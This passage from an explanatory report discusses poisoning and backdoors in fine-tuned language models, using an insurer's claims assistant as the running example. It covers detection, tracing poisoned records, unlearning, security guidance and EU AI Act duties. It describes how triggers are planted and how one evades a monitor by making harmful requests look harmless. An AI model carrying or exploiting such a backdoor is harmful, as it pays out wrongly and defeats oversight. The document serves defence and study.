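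Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base model can also flag a clean model as poisoned. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) points out that a model trained on records containing the trigger will learn to recognise it even if those records are honest. For example, an assistant trained on correctly routed claims from the garage would learn the garage's name. A fair test of a detector therefore has to include clean models whose training data contained the trigger.

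*BackFlush* (2026) instead detects a backdoor by planting another one, which a model learns more easily if it already has a backdoor. When the researchers planted a new trigger in a clean and a poisoned copy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the poisoned copy had a visibly lower loss within the first 20 steps. This method also requires a clean model for comparison.

Other researchers use probes, which are small classifiers that take as input the model's activations as it reads a prompt. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), probes on sleeper-agent models could distinguish triggered prompts from ordinary ones with a score above 99% on a standard measure of ranking. A probe is of little use before release unless the testers happen to supply the trigger. In live operation the attacker supplies it, so a probe that runs on every incoming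 claim could detect it.

*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* found that a trigger makes a harmful request look harmless in the model's internal representation, so a monitor that looks for harmful requests there could miss it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, although the researchers had planted the triggers themselves and knew what to look for. Switching off many of those features rarely stopped the language change, so a feature that detects a trigger does not necessarily cause the behaviour.

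The table compares the three studies with measured detection results for unknown triggers.

| Study | Models tested | Detected | False alarms | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | 47 poisoned, 270 million to 14 billion parameters | 36 of 41 with a fixed reply; 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models | Model files |
| *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops* | 6 poisoned, 3 to 15 billion parameters | The trigger appeared at least once for 5 of 6 | 2 in 1,185 iterations on clean models | Queries only |
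| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | GPT-2, Qwen and SmolLM2 models | All | 0 of 6 clean models after adjustment, 2 of 6 before | Weights of the base and tuned models, and clean models for comparison |

The collections used to test backdoor scanners contain a far higher proportion of poisoned models than an organisation is likely to meet. In one set described in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US research programme on backdoors, about half of the models had a backdoor. If only one in 1,000 models in a public library had a backdoor, and a scanner detected 88% of those and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, only about 8% of the models it flagged would have a backdoor. The true rate is unknown. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no public case in which investigators had confirmed a learned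 backdoor in the weights of a released model.

### What a passed test supports

How much a clean scan should reassure the insurer depends on whether the scanner can detect the kind of backdoor an attacker would use. Let P be the probability of a backdoor before the scan and d the share of such backdoors that the scanner detects. If false alarms are negligible, the probability after a clean scan is:

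$$\frac{P\,(1-d)}{P\,(1-d) + (1-P)}$$

Suppose the insurer initially puts the probability of a backdoor at 10%. If the scanner's detection rate, d, is 0.88, as it was for backdoors with fixed replies in Microsoft's test, a clean scan lowers that probability to about 1.3%. If the scanner detects only 20% of backdoors like one triggered by a garage's name in a claim, the probability falls to about 8%. Nobody has measured d for a claims assistant, so 8% may be closer to the truth.

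Behavioural tests have a similar limit. If the assistant makes no wrongful payments in n randomly chosen claims, the insurer can be 95% confident that the rate of wrongful payments across the ordinary mix of claims is below about 3/n, or 0.15% for 2,000 claims. That bound does not cover an attacker who knows the trigger, because they will put it in every claim they submit.

The insurer can make a narrower statement with much more confidence, such as "on these 50 claims, no garage's name made the assistant pay when it should have reviewed". The insurer should record the test claims, the garages it tried, the settings and the hash of the exact model so that the statement stays meaningful. A new adapter or further training produces a different model, so the insurer then has to repeat the tests.

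## Tracing and removing poisoned data after training

Suppose the altered claims passed every check, and the insurer has been using its assistant for three months. A handler then reports that the assistant proposed paying at once for a dented door repair priced at three times the usual amount. One wrong route is weak evidence of poisoning, because the assistant gets about 6% of ordinary claims wrong. But the handler can run the same claim again with other garages' names. If the route is "review" for all of them, the original garage's name changed the route, and the insurer has good reason to suspect its training data.

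### Restricting the assistant and securing the evidence

The insurer should stop relying on the assistant without waiting to learn the cause. Ignoring its proposals only for this garage would take less work, but there may be other triggers, so it is safer for handlers to decide every claim that the assistant would pay at once. If those are 60% of all claims, the extra work will soon make a quick repair worthwhile.

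Nobody should delete or retrain the assistant yet, because tracing requires the model that produced the output. The insurer needs copies of the claim's exact text, the adapter, the base model, the training file, the export script, the training settings and any checkpoints. It also has to suspend the automatic deletion of old logs and store everything where the suspected accounts cannot access it. Handlers should not change the false routes in the claims system until someone has copied them.

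### Searching by source, editor and date

If the claims system logs edits, finding the records may take only an afternoon. Suppose the log shows that someone used one account to change the route on 250 of the 275 claims that name the garage, all within six weeks in spring and after those claims had closed. The investigator can then list every other change made from that account. The list might include 31 more route changes from the same weeks, on claims that don't mention the garage. These may be ordinary corrections or part of a second backdoor, and an investigation that looked only at the suspicious output would probably miss them.

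Someone else may have used the account with a stolen password, so the investigator also needs the access logs. If the false routes all came from a labelling company instead, everything else in the same delivery is suspect.

This search fails if the logs do not go back far enough. It also finds no suspicious edits if policyholders planted the pattern through genuine claims. The insurer then has to trace the output back to the records.

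### Estimating which records caused an output

A record's influence on an output is the difference that training on the record made to it. The most direct way to measure this is to train the model again without the record:

$$I(q,k) = B(q;\theta) - B(q;\theta_{-k})$$

Here q is the suspicious claim, and B is the behaviour to explain, such as the model's score for "pay at once". The assistant's weights are θ, and θ₋ₖ are the weights after training without record k.

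At the insurer, this would take 100,000 training runs and reveal almost nothing. Under the simplified formula p = k/(k + m), removing one of the 250 altered claims lowers the probability of "pay at once" only from 0.9091 to 0.9088, because the model still learns the same rule from the other 249.

Influence estimates avoid the retraining. The simplest one approximates how much one more training step on record k would change B:

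$$\hat{I}(q,k) = -r\; \nabla B(q) \cdot \nabla \ell(k)$$

∇ℓ(k) lists how fast the record's loss rises as each weight increases, ∇B(q) lists the same for the behaviour, and r is the learning rate. The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. In an invented model with two weights, the second weight matters only when a claim names the garage, and ∇B(q) is (0.5, 2).

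| Record | ∇ℓ(k) | Estimated influence |
|---|---|---|
| Altered claim | (−0.1, −0.9) | 1.85 r |
| Windscreen claim, rightly paid at once | (−0.2, 0) | 0.10 r |
| Genuine claim from the garage, sent to review | (0.1, 0.9) | −1.85 r |

The classical influence function also accounts for how the other weights would readjust:

$$\hat{I}(q,k) = -\,\nabla B(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(k)$$

H is a table of how each weight's gradient changes as every other weight changes. For an adapter with only 65,536 numbers, it would have about 4.3 billion entries, so researchers approximate it. TracIn, a method that needs less computation, adds up the one-step estimates at several checkpoints from the original training run.

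### How accurate tracing is, and what it costs

Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, built the first tool for this task, for image and malware classifiers. Since poisoned records work as a group, their tool searches for groups:

1. It computes, for each record, the gradient that would make the model forget it, and uses these gradients to divide the records into two clusters.
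2. It adjusts a copy of the model to forget one cluster, and runs the suspicious input again.
3. If the copy is at least as confident in the wrong answer as the original was, the tool clears that cluster.
4. It repeats this on the remaining records until it cannot clear any more.

Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the tracing method identified were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. A trace took between 2 and 209 minutes. Influence functions scored below 69% on both measures on a set of small photographs, and on a much larger image collection they had not finished after 15 days on four graphics processors.

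Finding 96.8% of the insurer's altered claims would leave eight in the file, probably too few to plant the behaviour again. However, in the backdoor tests that used false labels, poisoned records made up 10% of the training data, forty times their share at the insurer.

The older estimates have worked less well on language models. In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on about 5,000 records, including 250 poisoned with a trigger and an answer with altered sentiment. Of the 250 records that influence functions ranked highest, only 4% to 6% were poisoned, about the same as picking at random. With their own method, RepT, the share was over 99%.

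RepT gives each record a signature that combines the model's activations at the end of the prompt with the gradient of its activations at the start of the answer. It then ranks the records by how closely their signatures match that of the suspicious case. In a related test on harmful training data, RepT took 22 minutes on a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20 hours for influence functions. RepT took about five hours on a model ten times as large. If the time grows in proportion to the number of records, the insurer's file would take seven or eight hours on similar hardware.

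In the backdoor test, only poisoned records began with the trigger, so a method that merely recognised the trigger would also have scored well. At the insurer, such a method would also flag the 25 honest claims from the garage. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this harder case in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, using 5,000 science questions that included 500 poisoned records and 500 in which the trigger appeared in a harmless context with the right answer. After training on them, Qwen3-8B gave the attacker's answer to 80.9% of the test questions meant to activate the backdoor.

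The results depended heavily on the choice of B. When B was the model's score for the attacker's answer, 94.7% of TracIn's 250 top-ranked records were poisoned, and TracIn flagged almost none of the harmless records that contained the trigger. When B was the loss on the whole response, a common default, the poisoned share fell to 56.8%. For three other estimators, that share was never above 32%.

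The researchers then removed the 500 records TracIn ranked highest and retrained the model. The attack's success rate fell to 5.3%, close to the 5.0% they got by removing every poisoned record. About 80 poisoned records must have remained, enough to plant a backdoor in some other experiments. The harmless records with the trigger may have counteracted them. TracIn did almost as well on a Gemma model but much worse on Llama-3.1-8B, so the result may not carry over to the insurer's own model.

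RepT and TracIn need the model's files, which a customer of a closed hosted service does not have. CodeTracer, which Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026) present in *Beware What You Autocomplete*, traces insecure code suggestions using only the training files and the reported output. A language model writes a structured description of the insecure behaviour, a search retrieves similar training files, and the language model judges whether each one shows the same behaviour. The researchers report high accuracy in tests that typically had 20 poisoned files among 80,000 clean ones. This works for insecure code because the flaw is visible in the poisoned file, whereas a falsified route can look just like a genuine one. The researchers also assume that users report bad outputs honestly.

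Tracing is also less useful when a behaviour comes from many ordinary records. *IF-GUIDE* (2025) used standard influence functions to choose up to 10% of the training data for removal, and retraining a small model without that data lowered toxicity by at most 10%.

A high influence score does not show that anyone tampered with a record, since legitimate records influence the model too. The insurer should use the ranking as a list of claims to check against the edit log, the payment ledger and old backups before it accuses anyone.

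### Following the records into other data and models

The 250 claims may have affected more than the assistant.

| Possible spread | How to find it | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Other models trained on the same file | Training logs that contain the file's hash | Restrict and test them |
| Claims that the assistant has routed since its launch | Search for the garage and check a sample of the rest | Judge them again and investigate wrongful payments |
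| Letters or example claims that the assistant wrote | Records of which model wrote which text | Keep them out of training |
| Models trained on that text | Training logs | Rebuild them without it |

The claims routed since the launch are easy to overlook. Suppose 40 of them name the garage, and busy handlers accepted the assistant's proposal each time. Those claims are now recorded as "pay at once", with a valid signature from an honest handler and no later edits. If the insurer deletes the 250 altered claims and retrains on a new export, these 40 could teach the model the same rule again.

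The insurer can't clear the assistant's texts for training just by reading them, because harmful records may have no visible fault, as with the number sequences described earlier. It has to exclude the assistant's texts based on their origin.

### Choosing a repair

| Repair | What it requires | Work at the insurer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A stored model from before the alteration | Minutes | It lacks recent claims and rules |
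| Retrain from the base model | Base weights, a repaired dataset and the settings | 3,125 steps | It keeps any altered records that the search missed |
| Retrain the affected parts | Separate models for separate parts of the data | Depends on how many parts contain altered records | Splitting the data can lower accuracy |
| Approximate unlearning | The model's files and a list of the poisoned records | Up to 10% of a training run in the main study | Some of the poison's effect remains |

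Returning to an earlier version is a good temporary measure if the insurer knows when the tampering began. If it can only guess, it should test the old version for the same behaviour before using it.

In *Hard to Forget*, Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld note that retraining from scratch without a set of records removes their influence completely, but takes a lot of computation. The insurer only has to repeat its short fine-tuning run, so retraining from the base model is normally its best option.

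Restoring the original routes is better than deleting the altered claims. Suppose the search missed eight of the 250. If the insurer deletes the other 242, the eight remain alongside only 25 honest claims that name the garage, and the probability of "pay at once" under the simplified formula is 8/33, or 24%. If it restores the 242 correct routes instead, there are 267 honest claims, and the probability falls to 8/275, or 3%. Restoring them requires a backup or a log of the old values. When the insurer distrusts a whole source and has no originals, it has to leave that source out.

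Retraining can take less computation if the insurer planned for it. In SISA, a method Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021, the developer splits the data among separate models, as in partition voting, and trains each model in stages, saving a checkpoint after each stage. To remove a record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, starting from the last checkpoint before that record. This saves little when the altered records are scattered over nearly all the parts. If the insurer had split the claims by regional office and one office had made all the alterations, the insurer would have to retrain only one model in five.

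### Whether a model can unlearn poisoned records

Approximate unlearning adjusts the poisoned model instead of replacing it. One method, gradient ascent, updates the model to increase its loss on the poisoned records. Other methods continue training on clean data, sometimes with added noise, or retrain only the last layers.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and on GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. They gave the methods advantages the insurer would lack, including a complete list of the poisoned records. Each method could use up to 10% of the original training compute, and none consistently matched retraining.

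The results varied with the attack. After 1,250 poisoned photographs lowered an image classifier's accuracy to about 70%, further training on clean data raised it to 86.7%, compared with 89.2% after retraining. Gradient ascent reduced the same classifier to random guessing. Further training on clean data usually failed against targeted attacks, even though ordinary accuracy stayed competitive. Most of the methods also passed a standard privacy test for whether a model retains traces of deleted records, so passing that test does not show the poison is gone.

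The researchers suggest two reasons for the failures and tested both reasons on simpler models. Poisoned records move the weights further than ordinary ones, so undoing the change takes more steps. They also move the weights in directions that clean records hardly affect, as in the simplified derivation for the garage's name.

Later evidence is somewhat more encouraging for repairs aimed at a known behaviour. Training on correct answers to the trigger weakened the German backdoor that Souly and colleagues had planted in GPT-3.5-Turbo. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) proposes a repair for summarisation models. The method measures each record's influence on 1,000 clean documents, checks the most influential 20% for signs of poisoning, and applies gradient ascent to the records it identifies. It assumes that each poisoned record has unusually high influence, which may not hold when the model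 learns the same rule from hundreds of them.

Unlearning is hard to justify at the insurer because it would save at most part of a short training run and would leave doubt about whether it had worked. It might help as a stopgap if the base weights were no longer available.

### Rebuilding and testing again

How quickly the insurer can rebuild depends on what it kept. Without the base weights, or a hosted service that still accepts training jobs, it has to choose another base model and repeat all its acceptance tests. Without earlier versions of the dataset, staff have to work out the original routes from letters and payments. If the training settings are missing, the new assistant will differ from the old one for reasons unrelated to the poison, which will make it harder to tell whether the repair worked.

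The insurer should keep an offline copy of the poisoned assistant as evidence and for comparison with the new one. It can run both on the claim that started the investigation, on every claim that names the garage, and on the acceptance test that inserts each garage's name into the same claims. If the old assistant favours this garage and the new one treats it like the others, the removed records very probably caused the behaviour.

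The tests should also cover other garages and types of claim, because removing data can itself trigger an attack. *Hidden Poison* describes planted records that have little effect while all of them remain in the training data, but cause an error of the attacker's choosing once someone has a subset of them removed. The researchers demonstrated this on image classifiers. A policyholder could try something similar by submitting claims and later asking the insurer to delete some of them under privacy law.

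If the new assistant still pays the garage's claims at once, the insurer should look for altered records it missed and for claims that the old assistant routed. It should also run the same tests on the base model, with the insurer's claims rules as a prompt, in case the backdoor was there before fine-tuning.

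## What security guidance and law require

Few of the checks described so far are compulsory. Security agencies and standards bodies recommend many of them, but most organisations don't have to follow the advice. The EU's AI Act is binding and names data poisoning, but its duties on poisoning cover only systems it classes as high-risk and apply from December 2027 at the earliest. More general data protection and IT security rules already require an insurer in the EU to protect its claims records, whether or not it trains a model on them.

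### The joint guidance on data security

The most detailed advice is in *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 guidance from the NSA and partner agencies in the US, Britain, Australia and New Zealand. It is for any organisation that uses AI in its daily work, especially government bodies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. It defines data integrity as the degree to which people can trust the data, given their origin, their history and whether they obey business rules. For data in transit, it uses a narrower definition that covers only whether someone can verify that no person or program changed the data unexpectedly.

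The guidance covers risks from the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and drift. Five of its ten recommendations directly concern integrity.

| Recommendation | At the insurer |
|---|---|
| Use reliable sources and track provenance | A signed, append-only database records where each claim came from and every change to it |
| Verify integrity in storage and transit | A program compares hashes after each export and upload |
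| Sign revisions | Whoever corrects a claim or a piece of user feedback meant for training signs the correction |
| Use trusted infrastructure | The training job runs in an isolated environment |
| Classify data and control access | The training file has a protection level, and only people who need it can open it |

The other five concern encryption, storage devices, privacy techniques, secure deletion and regular risk assessments.

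The agencies want organisations to use signatures that will withstand quantum computers, which could one day forge the kinds now in common use. This matters to the insurer because it may need to rely on a signature for as long as it keeps the claim.

The guidance also recommends that the training program verify the database's certificate each time it reads the data. If the check fails, the organisation should abort the training and audit the whole database. At the insurer, this rule would stop someone from dismissing a mismatch as a technical fault and training anyway.

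The chapter on maliciously modified data is less useful. It recommends removing statistically unusual records before every training run and combining several models so that poison affects only some of them. But earlier experiments showed that poisoned records need not be unusual and that rare but genuine claims often are. The agencies concede that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering the enormous datasets behind base models, and they call such filtering "a best-effort endeavor".

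The guidance tells organisations not to store suspicious data they find when checking a dataset before use, which could hinder an investigation. If the insurer followed this literally with a labelling company's delivery, it would throw away the evidence of who had falsified the routes. It would do better to keep the suspicious records somewhere the training job cannot read.

### NIST's taxonomy and draft controls

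NIST, the US standards institute, is working on more specific guidance. In January 2026, it circulated an outline of an overlay for using and fine-tuning predictive AI (NIST, 2026). An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's large catalogue of security controls for IT systems, and adapts them to one kind of system. The outline gives two examples, forecasting when machines will fail and screening job applicants.

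The insurer's assistant fits this category when it routes a claim. Its letter drafting is generative AI, which NIST plans to cover in a separate volume.

NIST starts from the attacks in its taxonomy, AI 100-2, which gives each type of attack a name and a code and describes known defences. It then matches the attacks to controls in the SP 800-53 catalogue and identifies the controls that an organisation with ordinary IT security should already have. The taxonomy, dated March 2025, is the only finished publication listed in NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025).

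The outline details 11 controls, several of which would help the insurer. For least privilege, it suggests giving programs such as the export script and the training job their own accounts instead of shared ones. It would also extend the required analysis of changes to the data pipeline, on the grounds that a minor configuration change can significantly alter a model's behaviour. Someone would therefore have to assess the effect of a new line in the export script before it ran.

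However, the controls closest to data integrity are among 48 others that the outline only lists. They include provenance, information integrity, an automated response to integrity violations, and accepting inputs only from trusted sources. The outline covers who should have access to training data, but not yet how to check that the data are unchanged.

The outline also calls for automated monitoring to identify poisoning attempts. Monitoring might well detect 250 edits from one account to closed claims, but it probably wouldn't detect false routes in a labelling company's delivery.

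NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project is behind schedule. NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025. The January outline moved the target to the third quarter, which ended in June. When NIST updated the project page on 20 October 2026, the page still offered only the outline and an earlier concept paper, with no generative-AI volume. The update also changed the project's name, because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". NIST plans to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources, and organisations will not have to use it.

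Two other voluntary texts give similar advice. In its baseline security standard for AI, EN 304 223, the European standards body ETSI asks developers to record where and when they obtained public training data, because people tend to discover poisoning only after training, if at all. The record lets a developer check whether its own files contain the poisoned material. OWASP includes data and model poisoning in its 2025 list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models. It advises teams to track where data came from, keep versions of their datasets and vet their suppliers.

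### Data quality and poisoning in the AI Act

The AI Act deals with poor data and tampering in separate articles. The European Commission's *Article 10* page sets out the data-quality duties as amended in July 2026, while its *Article 15* page gives the duty on poisoning as worded before those amendments. The table applies both articles to the insurer's file, assuming the insurer's assistant counts as high-risk.

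| | Article 10 | Article 15(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Data quality and governance | Resistance to attacks |
| Main duties | Use relevant and representative data; manage their origin, labelling and cleaning; look for bias and gaps | Take measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks on training data and pre-trained components |
| 2,500 honest mistakes | Covered, as errors in the data | Not covered |
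| 250 altered claims | Covered only as errors | Covered, as data poisoning |
| A backdoor in the base model | Not directly | Covered, as model poisoning |

Article 10 requires attention to the origin of data, so the insurer could use some of the same records to comply with both articles. But Article 10 does not mention tampering, and a statement of origin alone would not reveal the 250 altered claims.

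Article 15(5) first requires a system to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to exploit its vulnerabilities. A claims handler is an employee and may have permission to edit closed claims, so a company could argue that this duty does not extend to its own staff. The later sentence on data poisoning is not limited to third parties, and the measures it requires would have little value if they did not cover insiders, so it is safer to assume that they must.

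Article 15(4) requires systems that continue to learn in use to have measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The 40 claims that the poisoned assistant routed and busy handlers accepted could start such a loop if the insurer trained on them. It is less clear whether an assistant that the insurer retrains once a year "continues to learn".

### Which systems the Act covers, and from when

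Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a system can qualify in two ways. It can be a regulated product that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. It can also have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. In insurance, Annex III lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health policies. Sorting claims for car and home damage is probably outside it, so the insurer would have no duty under Article 15(5) to protect this assistant from poisoning. It would have that duty if it fine-tuned a similar model on old personnel files to rank job applicants.

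The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed these duties. One reason it gives is that the technical standards meant to show companies how to comply were late. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 for systems listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for regulated products (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*).

### When fine-tuning brings a provider's duties

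Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, usually the company that develops a system and sells it or puts it to use under its own name. A company that buys a system can also become its provider. According to the European Commission's *Article 25* page, this can happen when the company puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

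A company can change a system's purpose without training it. In one of Schnurr's examples, a company uses a general-purpose system to build a tool that ranks job applicants. The company only writes a prompt and sends in the CVs, but this makes it the provider of a high-risk system.

Fine-tuning matters mainly for the second route, substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the system's purpose. Schnurr describes a retailer that buys a system for screening outside applicants, then adds data from staff performance reviews, uses the system for promotions and has it analyse video recordings. Together, these changes are likely to be substantial. If the retailer only retrained the system on the latest 12 months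 of applications, the answer would be less clear, since performance might still change for some groups. As of June 2026, the Commission had not yet published its guidelines on this. Schnurr's paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in which changes count as substantial.

A company that removed poisoned records and retrained a high-risk system could also need a new assessment before using it again. Schnurr lists fine-tuning on different data and unlearning among the changes that can affect compliance. The company can reduce this risk by describing such repairs in the first assessment. General EU product guidance also treats software repairs as maintenance if they do not affect compliance, and it does not require companies to repeat tests on unaffected parts.

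Under the amended Article 25, the original provider must help a new provider by supplying technical documentation, disclosing known limitations and failure modes, and giving targeted access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider clearly stated that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Suppliers of models, tools and services for high-risk systems must also agree in writing on the information and access they will provide. This requirement could give an organisation a legal basis for asking a base model's developer about the model's training data. It might also apply to a labelling company, if labelling counts as a service "used" in the system.

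Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, such as the language model that the insurer starts from. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) reports that the Commission generally presumes that someone who modifies such a model becomes the provider of a new one if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

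Ordinary fine-tuning is far below that threshold. Suppose the insurer's claims average 500 tokens, for a total of 50 million, and the base model was trained on 10 trillion. Fine-tuning uses about the same compute per token as the original training, so one pass through the file uses about one 200,000th of the original compute. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that even a company that exceeded the threshold would have duties only for its modification. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* says the guidelines are not legally binding, though the Commission will use them to guide enforcement.

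A company that stays below the threshold still has its other duties. In an example from CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that builds a chatbot on someone else's model and sells it under its own brand is the provider of the chatbot system. If the chatbot were high-risk, Articles 10 and 15 would apply to it no matter how little the company had fine-tuned the model.

### How much verification is enough

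The texts leave the amount of checking largely to the organisation.

| Text | Legal force | Level required |
|---|---|---|
| *AI Data Security* | Advice | Verify data before use "as much as possible" |
| NIST outline | Unfinished and voluntary | Meet "organization-defined quality metrics" before deployment |
| AI Act, Article 10 | Binding for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Data free of errors "to the best extent possible" |
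| AI Act, Article 15(5) | The same | Measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" |

A regulator has good reason not to set a fixed sample size for searches of the data, because the size needed depends on how many records an attacker changes, which the regulator does not know in advance. To have a 95% chance of including an altered claim, a random sample of the insurer's file needs about 1,200 claims if 250 in the file are altered, but about 12,000 if only 25 are.

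Provenance is easier to regulate because an inspector could check whether a company had met specific requirements. A rule could require a signed history for every training record, a second person's approval for any change to a closed record, and a hash check before each training run. The joint guidance recommends signed histories and hash checks. The Act does not specify any of the three measures, though technical standards under it may eventually do so.

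Until then, an organisation with a high-risk system has to decide how far its measures should go and be able to defend that decision. It should write down who can change the data, which attacks it considered, which checks it ran and what it decided not to check. A regulator deciding whether the measures were "appropriate" would probably look at recognised practice, so voluntary guidance may have some influence on the decision.

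Very little public evidence shows how many organisations follow this advice. The Act's duties on training data do not yet apply, so no regulator has had to enforce them, and the joint guidance does not require organisations to report their progress. The spread of signing tools is only indirect evidence, and these tools are more widely used for models than for datasets. An insurer that wants to know how well a labelling company protects its data should therefore ask for a signed manifest, a sample of the edit log and the results of the last audit.
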